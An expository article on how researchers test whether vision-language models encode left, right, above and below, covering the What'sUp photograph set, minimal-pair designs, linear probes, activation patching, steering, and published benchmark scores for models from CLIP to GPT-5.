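# Spatial-relation minimal pairs: testing whether vision-language models encode left, right, above and below

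## How a vision-language model takes in an image, and how its hidden states are tested

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. These models have often failed at simple spatial questions, such as whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate. Spatial minimal pairs test for this failure. Each pair consists of two images that show the same objects and differ only in their spatial relation, so the cup is left of the plate in one and right of it in the other. A model that answers "left" regardless of the image gets only one of the two right. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed household objects in this way for their What'sUp dataset, which several later studies reuse. Those studies also compare the vectors that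 the two images produce at each stage of the model, and edit them to see whether the answer changes.

### From photograph to answer

Given a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate and the question "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?", most current models run a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, in that order.

The vision encoder first cuts the photograph into small square patches. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) describes a typical case in which a 336-by-336-pixel image is cut into patches 14 pixels on a side, giving a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. A few dozen patches might show the cup, a larger number the plate, and the rest the table and the wall. The encoder, a transformer, represents each patch as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates all the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some information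 from the other vectors into each one. Attention in the encoder runs in all directions across the image, so the vector for a patch of cup may already hold information about the plate.

The projector, also called an adapter, connector or merger, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Its outputs are the visual tokens, each of which represents a small region of the image. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL groups neighbouring patches and passes each group through a small two-layer network. Each group is a block of two by two patches, so one visual token covers a square of 28 pixels a side. Qwen2.5-VL's successor, Qwen3-VL, also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the visual tokens' vectors at the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical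 Report*, 2025). Replacing the visual tokens only at the language model's input would therefore leave some information from the original image in place in Qwen3-VL.

The language model receives a single sequence of tokens, normally a system instruction, then the visual tokens, then the question, split into words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a vector, the hidden state, which each layer updates. The model uses the hidden state of the final token before the answer to score every word that could come next. If "left" scores higher than "right", the model answers "left". Researchers often compare these scores (logits) directly instead of using the generated text, which lets them measure how strongly the model favors one answer. The information that the cup is on the left has to get from a few hundred visual tokens to the final token's position.

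### What the image tokens cannot contain

Attention in the language model is causal, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) note in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* that most developers recommend placing the image before the question. In that order, the question cannot affect the visual tokens. The researchers compared the hidden states of the patches in Qwen3-VL with those from the image shown alone, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.91 with the question after the image, and they attribute the difference from 1 to the system instruction. With the question first, the average was 0.86, and 0.62 in the patches whose hidden states changed most. Question-first prompts also gave clearly worse answers in four of the five models they tried, which is a practical reason to put the image first.

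The same rule holds inside the image, so the token for the top left corner attends to no other image token, while the one for the bottom right corner attends to all of them. Google's Gemma 3 is an exception. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* that its image tokens attend to one another in both directions but still cannot attend to a question that follows.

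In the cup and plate example, the visual tokens may encode "cup", "left side of the picture" and perhaps even "left of a plate". They cannot encode that the question is about the cup, because the question comes later in the sequence. Any step that depends on this information has to happen at the question tokens or after them.

### Where position enters

Apart from its position code, a vision encoder treats a patch in nearly the same way wherever the patch lies, so a model needs some signal to tell the left side of a picture from the right. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, separate the possible signals:

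- The content of the patches carries some direction of its own, such as the side on which the cup's handle sticks out.
- The vision encoder's position code marks the row and column of each patch; Qwen2.5-VL applies it as a rotation in every layer, whereas the model InternVL3 adds a learned vector once at the start.
- The language model gives every visual token a position id, which in Qwen2.5-VL has separate parts for time, height and width and in InternVL3 is a running count.
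- The token order, usually row by row, could also tell a causal model what lies where.

Mirroring a photograph changes which content goes with which position in all of these signals at once, so it can show that a model responds to layout, but not which signal it responds to.

### Swapping the objects and swapping their roles

In the question about the cup and the plate, the cup is the target, the object to be located, and the plate is the reference, the landmark used to locate it. These terms come from *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026); linguists call them figure and ground. Swapping the objects' positions in the photograph while keeping the same question, called a location swap, reverses the right answer. So does swapping the target and reference in the question while keeping the same photograph, which is called a role reversal.

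| | Photograph | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cup left of plate | Is the cup to the left or right of the plate? | left |
| Location swap | cup right of plate | Is the cup to the left or right of the plate? | right |
| Role reversal | cup left of plate | Is the plate to the left or right of the cup? | right |

The location swap tests whether a model recovers where the objects are, and the role reversal tests whether it keeps track of which object to locate. Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right also exposes a model that gives the same answer every time. Song and colleagues gave two text-only language models written descriptions of simple scenes. Each model reached 50% accuracy by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but scored 0% on both kinds of pair.

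What counts as a minimal pair varies between papers. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) swaps the objects in the question, a role reversal, and calls the results minimal contrastive pairs. For everyday photographs, where the objects can't be rearranged, *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mirrors the whole image instead. This reverses the spatial relation, but it also reverses the background and the objects themselves, including details such as a cup's handle, so the control is looser than in a pair of staged photographs.

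### Reading and editing hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. They collect hidden states *h* from many images, label each one "left" or "right", and look for a matrix *W* and a vector *b* such that

ŷ = *W h* + *b*

gives the higher score to the correct label. They then try the classifier on images that played no part in the fitting. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, fitted probes to visual tokens from 90 images, to predict which of three positions an object occupied, and reached nearly perfect accuracy on 30 further images. With a separate probe at every layer, researchers can also follow where a property becomes easier or harder to read. Wu and colleagues did so for the kind of object each patch shows: accuracy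 fell at the projector and recovered inside the language model.

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the model itself extracts it, because *W* and *b* are the researcher's additions and the model's later layers may ignore what they pick out. Cui, Prakash and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own probes and then intervene on the model.

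The usual intervention is activation patching, also called interchange intervention or causal patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the cup and plate example, the researcher runs the model on the swapped photograph and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the original photograph with the same question. At one layer of this second run, the researcher replaces the hidden states of a chosen group of tokens with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the answer changes from "left" to "right". The chosen group might be all the visual tokens, only those that show the two objects, the words "cup" and "plate", or the final token. Repeating this for each group and layer shows where replacing the states changes the answer.

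Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect on a scale from 0 to 1:

recovery = [P(patched) − P(original)] / [P(swapped) − P(original)]

Each P is the probability of "right", the correct answer for the swapped photograph, in the run named in brackets. Suppose it is 0.10 in the original run, 0.90 in the swapped run and 0.50 after patching. The recovery is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on this probability, and 1 means the patch raised it all the way to its value in the swapped run.

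Kang and colleagues compute the same kind of ratio, but from the probability of the original answer. Song and colleagues use the gap between the two answers' logits, but mostly report the share of pairs in which the preferred answer switches. A recovery of 0.4 in one paper and a rate of 40% in another are therefore different quantities. The ratio is also unreliable unless the two runs differ clearly. When Kang and colleagues changed the image's colours, which should not affect left and right, instead of mirroring it, the ratio varied between about −20 and 20.

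For a similar reason, Salazar et al. and Song et al. patch only pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. Their maps show how the model reaches correct answers, and extending them to its mistakes requires further evidence.

A recovery near 1 shows that the copied states were enough to produce the other answer. How much this reveals depends on the layer, because a hidden state carries forward what earlier layers computed. Copying the final token's state at the last layer, for example, just copies the finished answer. A recovery near 0 is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when two parts of a network can each do the same job, changing one may not change the output. Recovery is also certain to be zero when the patched visual tokens precede the question, because their states are identical before and after a role reversal and patching replaces each state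 with itself. Song and colleagues found recovery near zero in this case.

Steering leaves the hidden state in place and adds a chosen vector to it:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. A natural choice for *v* is the average state of objects on the right minus the average state of objects on the left. Song and colleagues first subtract each kind of object's own average, to remove whatever is specific to cups or plates. Adding *v* at the word "cup" and subtracting it at the word "plate" should push the answer from "left" towards "right", with the photograph unchanged. The weights of a probe can also serve as *v*, and Cui, Prakash and colleagues add such weights to every visual token.

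Steering tests a single direction, whereas patching transfers everything that differs between two runs, so successful steering shows more precisely which part of the state matters. However, adding any large vector may disrupt the model. When Kang and colleagues tested 11 models, random vectors of the same length as the spatial ones reversed a median of 29.5% of answers, so only the effect beyond such a baseline counts as evidence about location. Even then, steering shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but not how far the model's states move along it in ordinary use.

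Researchers using these tools have reached three views. Kamath and colleagues took the poor scores of 18 models as a sign that such models learn little about spatial relations, which suggests that they barely encode them. Kang and colleagues hold that an object's location becomes attached to its name in the question, so that the hidden state of the word "cup" encodes where the cup is. Cui, Prakash and colleagues trace the layout mainly to the vision encoder, which spreads it across all the image tokens, including those for the background. The choice between these views depends on four disputed questions: whether a position probe detects a relation between two objects or only a coordinate, which position signal the models use, whether the answer reaches the final token from the image tokens or from the words of the question, and why a model that encodes the right relation can still give the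 wrong answer.

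## What'sUp and other image sets that change only the relation

### The What'sUp photographs

What'sUp contains 820 photographs of household objects, in 205 sets of four. Each set shows the same two objects in four arrangements. In subset A, one object, such as a mug, is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table, chair or armchair. In subset B, both objects are on a black tabletop, with one in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other. Kamath and colleagues used a tripod and kept the framing and lighting nearly constant, so the photographs in a set differ almost only in where the objects are. "Left" and "right" always mean the viewer's left and right.

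The What'sUp paper gives 408 images for subset A and 412 for subset B, but the two numbers seem to be swapped. Cui, Yang and colleagues count 412 images in subset A, and the percentages in the What'sUp paper fit 103 four-image sets in A and 102 in B.

Each photograph comes with four captions that differ only in the preposition, such as "a mug on a table" and "a mug under a table", and the model has to choose the right one. Most of the models from 2023 score how well a caption matches an image, so Kamath and colleagues took the highest-scoring caption as the answer. For two models that generate text, they asked four yes-or-no questions ("Is the mug on the table?") and compared the probabilities of "yes".

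All four prepositions occur equally often in each subset, so a model that always assumes the most usual arrangement, such as a mug on a table, is right for only one photograph in four. Such assumptions matter mostly in subset A, because in subset B the two objects are closer in size and no arrangement is much more usual than another.

### COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial

Kamath and colleagues also built two larger sets from existing photographs. COCO-spatial has 2,687 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. GQA-spatial has 1,451 images from GQA, a set of questions about similar scenes. Every object named in a caption fills at least 3% of the image. Each image has only two captions, with opposite prepositions, because a dog in an ordinary photograph can be both above a ball and to the left of it.

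Neither set includes a second photograph of the same objects, such as a dog and a ball, with their positions swapped. The backgrounds are often cluttered, and the objects are mostly in expected positions, so a model can guess the relation. Kamath and colleagues note that GPT-1, a text-only model, scored 27 percentage points above chance on the spatial questions in VALSE, an earlier test that also used such photographs.

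Many of the items ask only whether a single object is on the left or right, or at the top or bottom, of the picture, not how two objects are related. Song and colleagues count 440 object pairs, in 295 images, in the two-object part of COCO-spatial. In *An Empirical Analysis on Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models* (2024), Shiri, Guo and colleagues count 291 questions in the two-object part of GQA-spatial. They also found that, of all 1,451 GQA-spatial items, 1,032 contrast left with right, 393 top with bottom, and only 26 front with behind. The published overall scores weight the one-object and two-object parts equally, so half of each score comes from questions about a position in the picture. The two-object scores are therefore the ones to compare with What'sUp.

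### Single, pair-wise and set-wise accuracy

Kamath and colleagues score What'sUp in three ways. Single accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model chooses the right caption. Pair-wise accuracy counts a pair of photographs with opposite prepositions, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it, only if the model chooses the right caption for both. Set-wise accuracy counts a set only if the model chooses the right caption for all four photographs.

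A model that guesses among four captions is right with probability 1/4 on one photograph, (1/4)² = 1/16 on a pair and (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 on a set. Other simple strategies give quite different patterns:

| Strategy in subset A | Single | Pair-wise | Set-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among the four captions | 25% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| Always answer "left of" | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell on/under from left/right, then guess which of the two | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
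| Get "on" and "under" right, otherwise answer "left of" | 75% | 50% | 0% |

The last row shows that single accuracy can mislead, since a model could score 75% without ever telling left from right. In 2023, BLIP-VQA, a version of BLIP trained further on questions about images, came fairly close to this pattern. On subset A it scored 57.8% on single photographs, 44.2% on pairs (91 of 206) and 1.9% on sets (2 of 103), so in 87 sets it got exactly one of the two pairs right. It probably handled one contrast, perhaps on and under, much better than the other.

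When a question offers two options, their order can also affect the answer. Shiri and colleagues found an extreme case when they changed the captions of GQA-spatial. For example, if a lamp was to the left of a sofa, option A would become "the sofa is left of the lamp" and option B would remain "the lamp is right of the sofa". Both mean the same thing and are wrong, so the correct choice was an added "none of the above". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose B in 275 of 288 cases, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 did so in 284 of 291.

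The same two models scored about 16% and 15% on the original two-object captions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The description of the changed captions suggests that the correct caption was always option A. If so, a preference for option B would explain these scores better than poor visual perception would.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues guard against this by asking every question twice, once with "left or right" and once with "right or left", and counting it as correct only if both answers are correct. Random guessing then succeeds 1/4 of the time, and always choosing the first option never succeeds. But a model that always answers "left" still passes whenever "left" is correct. For the What'sUp images in their experiments, they therefore require success on both the left and the right example, which lowers chance to 1/16 and rules out a model that always answers "left".

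### Other ways to make a pair

Taking 820 photographs by hand is slow, and researchers have found several quicker ways to reverse a relation. Each one changes something besides the relation:

| How researchers make the pair | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object around a fixed reference | background, camera, reference object | the target's place in the picture |
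| Exchange two objects | background, the two places that the objects fill | each object's place in the picture |
| Mirror the whole image | the objects and scene, apart from their orientation | lettering, handles, background layout |
| Match two existing photographs | the kinds of object | nearly everything else |
| Reverse the roles in the question | every pixel | which object the question names first |

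A mug to the left of a table is usually also in the left part of the picture, so a model can answer correctly from the mug's position without comparing it with the table's. A probe can succeed in the same way. Swapping the two objects keeps both positions filled, but if one is on the left of the picture and the other on the right, the position of the object being asked about is still enough to determine the answer.

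Song and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing three coloured shapes in a row or column on a white canvas and asking about all six ordered pairs. In a row, the middle shape is to the right of one neighbour and to the left of the other. A model that knew only the target's position, and never compared it with the other shape's, would still get the four questions about the outer shapes right and on average one of the two about the middle shape, for an accuracy of 83%.

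Drawn shapes let researchers fully control colour, size and position, but they leave out much of what makes real photographs hard. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier point out that the spheres common in synthetic scenes have no front or back, but people often describe positions relative to the front of an object. One of their photographs shows a potted plant that is to the left of a bench from the viewer's perspective but to the right from the bench's. They accept a caption if it is true from either perspective. What'sUp also includes objects with a front, such as chairs and armchairs, but accepts only the viewer's perspective.

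Visual Spatial Reasoning uses real photographs from COCO. An annotator sees two images that each contain, for example, a cat and a laptop, and picks one of 71 relations that is true in one image and false in the other. The resulting dataset has 10,972 captioned examples covering 66 relations, far more variety than in What'sUp. However, the two photographs show different cats in different rooms, so a change in a model's answer could come from many things besides the relation.

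Mirroring a photograph horizontally reverses left and right exactly, although a model may notice the change from reversed lettering or hands. Turning a photograph upside down is a less reliable way to reverse "on" and "under", because "on" depends on support as well as height. A lamp hanging from the ceiling can be above a table without being on it. If a photograph of a mug on a table is turned upside down, the bottom of the mug still touches the tabletop, so "on" may still describe the image.

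Cui, Yang and colleagues tested three models on subset A with the photographs mirrored vertically and horizontally. Between 28% and 50% of the answers about "on" and "under" stayed the same after the vertical mirror, compared with 0% to 4% of the answers about left and right after the horizontal one. The instructions didn't tell the models to judge the image as displayed, so some of the unchanged answers may be reasonable. All the vertical examples in subset A involve "on" or "under", so a difference between its left/right and on/under results could come from the direction or from the kind of relation, such as support.

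Min and colleagues reverse the roles in questions about distance too. They take the object in the correct answer to an existing question as the target and pick the reference at random from the other options. Reversing the roles usually also changes the order in which the objects are mentioned, because the target usually comes first. Song and colleagues therefore also write questions that begin with the reference ("Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?"), so that role and order of mention can vary separately.

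### Scores in 2023 and since

All 18 models tested in 2023 did badly on What'sUp. They got between 24.1% and 47.8% of single photographs right, with BLIP-VQA scoring highest, while people got all of a sample of 100 items right. The best model scores were 71.0% on COCO-spatial and 68.1% on GQA-spatial, while people scored 97.3% and 99.0%. No model got more than 2.9% of the sets right in either subset of What'sUp. Some models did worse than guessing on pairs. One version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, scored 30.3% on single photographs in subset A but only 0.5% on pairs, where guessing would score 6.25%. This suggests that it often gave the same answer to both photographs.

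Most of these models compare images with captions and lack the large language model that later systems use to answer questions. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, ran the same tests on newer models. In the table, the BLIP-VQA scores come from Kamath and colleagues and the rest come from Deng and colleagues. The last two columns cover only questions about two objects.

| Model | A, single | A, set-wise | B, single | B, set-wise | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
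|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8% | 1.9% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 60.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.7% | 5.9% | 63.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 53.4% | 83.6% | 49.0% | 89.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
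| Chance | 25% | 0.4% | 25% | 0.4% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, failed on one set in subset A and two in subset B, so What'sUp can hardly distinguish between models released since. Even the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B got 99% of the sets in subset A right. GPT-4o's results show why set-wise scores are useful. It chose the right caption for 62.7% of the photographs in subset B but got every photograph right in only 6 of the 102 sets.

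A high score on What'sUp doesn't guarantee an equally high score on everyday photographs. Both Qwen3-VL models in the table scored far higher than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp but lower on the two-object part of COCO-spatial.

Differences of a few points between papers may come from the prompt or the scoring. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B in subset A, Cui, Yang and colleagues measured 85.0% on left and right and 98.1% on "on" and "under". That averages about 92%, compared with 86.2% in the test by Deng and colleagues. In the first test, most of the model's errors concerned left and right.

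Song and colleagues tested ten open models on 384 What'sUp photographs from both subsets, with two-option questions such as "Is the mug to the left or right of the table?" They compared accuracy on the original questions with how often a model was right both before and after a location swap, and both before and after a role reversal:

| Model | Accuracy | Location-swap consistency | Role-reversal consistency |
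|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.35% | 72.57% | 75.15% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 88.85% | 77.39% | 83.53% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.85% | 78.31% | 81.03% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 89.15% | 78.75% | 83.51% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 88.97% | 76.50% | 83.09% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.60% | 86.53% | 89.36% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.32% | 92.23% | 94.30% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 94.72% | 88.49% | 92.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.31% | 88.49% | 89.17% |
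| Pixtral-12B | 84.49% | 70.33% | 72.88% |

The size of the drop from accuracy to consistency shows what kind of errors a model makes. A drop alone doesn't reveal a special weakness, because consistency is always lower than accuracy unless all the errors come in pairs. On role reversals, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B has an accuracy of 88.85% and a consistency of 81.03%. A pair with one right answer counts half toward accuracy and not at all toward consistency, so the share of such pairs is twice the difference, or about 15.6%. Both answers were wrong in only about 3.3% of pairs, so when the model failed a pair, it had usually given the same answer to both questions.

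All ten models were less consistent on location swaps than on role reversals. Small differences between the two photographs in a location swap may contribute to the gap.

The same models did much better on drawn shapes. Five of them, including Pixtral-12B, scored 100% on accuracy and both kinds of consistency. But Pixtral-12B had the lowest accuracy of the ten models on What'sUp, so perfect results on simple drawings are weak evidence of how well a model will do on photographs.

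Song and colleagues also replaced each image with a blank one and described the scene in text. Every model did worse, on both the shapes and the photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on What'sUp, for example, fell from 94.31% to 80.48%. The description already stated where the objects were, so seeing them can't be the only difficulty.

### What near-perfect scores leave untested

A model could get every photograph in subset A right by finding where the mug is in the picture and ignoring the exact position of the table. The four captions also name the two objects in the same order, so the original test doesn't check whether a model can handle captions that swap their roles. The photographs have been public since 2023, and newer models may have seen them in training.

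Each What'sUp image also has only two objects to consider, against a plain background. Deng and colleagues wrote similar questions about frames from indoor videos, with six possible relations between two objects, including in front of and behind. GPT-5 scored 87.0% on these questions and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 76.0%, although both had single accuracies above 99% on What'sUp.

In 2024, Shiri and colleagues asked about positions from the camera's point of view and from that of a person in the picture. On their set of questions about one or two objects, GPT-4o answered 73.6% correctly from the camera's point of view and 43.75% from the person's.

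Deng and colleagues also showed models two views of the same room and asked which way the camera had moved and turned. GPT-5 reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed answers and false ones) of 0.66 on one of their two sets of scenes and 0.64 on the other, where guessing gives 0.50 and people reached 0.91. Exchanging the two views should reverse the answer, as a location swap does within a single image. GPT-5 reversed its answer in 59.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

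## The view that models barely encode the relation

After the low What'sUp scores of 2023, Kamath and colleagues asked whether vision-language models had learned spatial relations at all. They looked most closely at CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for captions. Each encoder produces a single vector, and the inner product of the two measures how well the caption matches the image. To get one vector per image, CLIP-type encoders pool the vectors of all its patches, for example by averaging them or by collecting their information in one extra token.

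### The analogy test

In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Kamath and colleagues looked for the same regularity in CLIP's image vectors. With I(·) as the vector for a photograph, they computed

I(mug on table) − I(mug under table) + I(bowl under table)

and checked whether the result was closer to I(bowl on table) than to the photographs of the bowl under, left of or right of the table. If CLIP encoded "on" and "under" in the same way for every object, the difference between the two mug photographs would also turn a bowl under the table into a bowl on it.

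The 25 objects form 25 × 24 ordered pairs and the four prepositions form 4 × 3, which together give 7,200 analogies. Four CLIP-type models got an average of 9% of them right. For comparison, the researchers edited photographs to make objects red, yellow, green or blue, and tested 7,200 analogies between colours. The models averaged 61% on these. They also chose the right caption for every colour, but for only 31% of the spatial arrangements.

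The 9% score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four candidates, probably because one candidate, the photograph of the bowl under the table, is also part of the sum. If CLIP's vectors for the two mug photographs differ only slightly, the result stays closest to that bowl photograph and the analogy fails. The colour test has the same problem, so the gap between 9% and 61% still counts against CLIP.

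However, the colour versions came from digital edits, while every spatial arrangement needed a new photograph. Kamath and colleagues report that even JPEG compression changes CLIP's image vectors considerably, so accidental differences between photographs may have lowered the spatial score. The test also detects only one kind of encoding, a difference vector that all objects share.

### Why training might not teach the relation

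Kamath and colleagues looked for causes in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. Common spatial prepositions such as "under" and "left of" appear in only about 0.2% of its captions. People rarely write down what is obvious, such as a house being above the water, and they often prefer looser phrases such as "next to". Even when captions do include spatial prepositions, the viewpoint varies, so "in front of" an object may mean closer to the camera or on the side that the object faces.

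The way CLIP learns may be a bigger problem. In contrastive training, the model has to match each image in a batch of about 32,000 with its own caption. A batch can include several breeds of dog, so learning to distinguish a Bernese mountain dog from other breeds helps. But a batch will rarely include both "a dog on a table" and "a dog under a table", so a model can do very well while ignoring the preposition. Kamath and colleagues offered this explanation as a hypothesis.

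Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested whether more spatial captions would be enough for CLIP to learn the relation. They trained 24 models from scratch on 373,528 annotated images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, up to 100%. Accuracy on left and right in What'sUp averaged 50.0% and did not rise with that share, so the rarity of prepositions can't be the whole explanation. Even when every caption stated a relation, the text vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. This supports the argument that contrastive training does little to separate the two words, because they occur in nearly identical contexts. However, each model processed only about 29 million training examples, far fewer than most public CLIP models.

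Ambiguous viewpoints seem to have been less of a problem, at least for later models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* that most models clearly prefer the viewer's perspective, as English speakers usually do, but apply it inconsistently. GPT-4o, for instance, had a clear preference when interpreting left and right but hardly any when interpreting front and back.

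### Attempts to train the relation into CLIP

CLIP might simply favor some captions regardless of the image. To correct for this, Kamath and colleagues subtracted each caption's average score over a large set of other images. This re-normalisation hardly changed the What'sUp results. They then trained one version of CLIP further on three sets of captions:

| Further training of CLIP ViT-B/32 | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
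|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Spatial captions for COCO and GQA images, mixed with ordinary captions | 26.7% | 63.9% | 59.5% |
| 4 million LAION captions with prepositions | 33.1% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| The same LAION captions, plus copies with the opposite preposition | 29.3% | 44.4% | 46.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Training CLIP on COCO and GQA images improved its performance on new images from the same sources but lowered its What'sUp score. CLIP may have learned where objects usually are in everyday scenes, which doesn't help with unusual arrangements such as a dog on a table.

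The copies with the opposite preposition, known as hard negatives, should have forced CLIP to use the preposition, but CLIP failed to fit the training data. Its loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the hard negatives. The true and reversed captions had similar losses, so Kamath and colleagues concluded that CLIP could narrow the choice to those two captions but not pick the right one. Two other versions of CLIP showed the same pattern.

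That conclusion doesn't fully explain the loss of 5.0. If the loss is the usual average cross-entropy, a model that divided its probability evenly between the two captions would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss of 5.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the right caption. Something else probably went wrong in training too, which makes the experiment weaker evidence that CLIP can't learn the relation.

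In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) used contrastive training to teach small encoders left and right in a much simpler setting, one-dimensional scenes with one or two objects. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou worked with photographs and put the exact left-right reversal of each example in the same batch, but accuracy on What'sUp was still only 47% to 53%.

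There may also be a limit in principle. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite a 2025 result by Kang, Song, Gkioxari and Perona, in *Is CLIP ideal?*, that no joint image-text space like CLIP's can represent spatial relations if it also represents what is in the image, which attribute belongs to which object, or negation.

### How much of the relation word survives in a caption vector

The strongest recent evidence for this view concerns text. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) took descriptions of photographs and changed one relation word in each, for example from "A cup is on a table" to "A cup is beneath a table". Most captions had five such sentences. Garg and Shani made 1,491 of these edits across 16 relations, and 2,400 similar edits to colour words across 12 colours.

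Their main results come from the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32. They read the hidden state in its last layer at the marker that ends the caption, which CLIP uses to produce the caption vector. They fitted a linear probe to name the relation in the original captions, then applied it to edited captions for other images. Their measure, Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability (EICS), is

EICS = P(the probe names the new relation) − 1/|C|

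where |C| is the number of possible answers. Chance is therefore 0, and the maximum for 16 relations is 0.938. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to a bag of words, which just counts how often each word occurs in the caption.

| What the probe reads | EICS, colours | EICS, relations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end-of-caption marker | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Average hidden state of all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
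| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Hidden states of the edited word itself | 0.917 | 0.930 |

At the end-of-caption marker, the probe identified the new relation about 13% of the time, compared with 43% from word counts. For colours, the two accuracies were nearly equal. The probe could identify the relation almost perfectly at the relation word, so CLIP loses most of this information when it compresses the caption into one vector.

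Caption length explains part of the loss. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, CLIP's score for relations rose to 0.487, or 52% of the score from word counts. They also swapped the two objects, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A probe distinguished the original from the swapped version only 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have succeeded partly because one version is more plausible.

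These edits changed only the captions, so the results show that CLIP's caption vector records the relation word poorly. They don't show that its image vector records the layout poorly. Garg and Shani also ran one test that compared the captions with the photographs. When the edit changed the relation, CLIP scored the original caption higher only 34% of the time. A rate this far below 50% suggests that CLIP gives higher scores to some of the replacement words regardless of what the image shows.

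The researchers also tested SigLIP, another model that compares images with captions, and LLaVA-1.5, which generates text. SigLIP scored 0.038 for relations. For LLaVA-1.5, they read the last token of the prompt in the language model, which scored 0.115 for relations and 0.143 for colours, both far below the score for word counts. These low scores matter less than they do for CLIP, because LLaVA-1.5 scored at least 0.86 at the edited words, and a language model can attend to those words directly when it answers, without needing a summary of the caption.

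### Answers that don't depend on the image

A model that generates text could still answer spatial questions from patterns learned in training rather than from the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the image with a grey blank of the same size. The questions came from ViewSpatial-Bench, which tests directions from the camera's point of view, and each offered two opposite answers. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is the average of the model's accuracy on each of the two answers, so always giving the same one scores 50%.

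| Question | Right image | Grey blank | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| Front or back | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The model's answers clearly depended on the image for left and right, but not for above and below. For front and back, the model did worse with the image than without it, so it picked up relevant information from the image but tended to give the opposite answer.

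Liao and colleagues describe the vertical result as a habit of answering "above", since the model was right on about 99% of the questions where that was correct and 40% of the others. This habit can't fully explain the result, because always answering "above" would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, not 70%. The names of the objects probably helped. For example, a model could guess that a lamp is above a rug without using the image.

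The experiment also shows that probe results can be mistaken for proof of hidden visual knowledge. A probe on the model's final token told above from below with 94% accuracy, higher than for either of the other directions. Strengthening the direction the probe had found raised accuracy by 21 points, but the same change raised it by 19 points when the image was blank.

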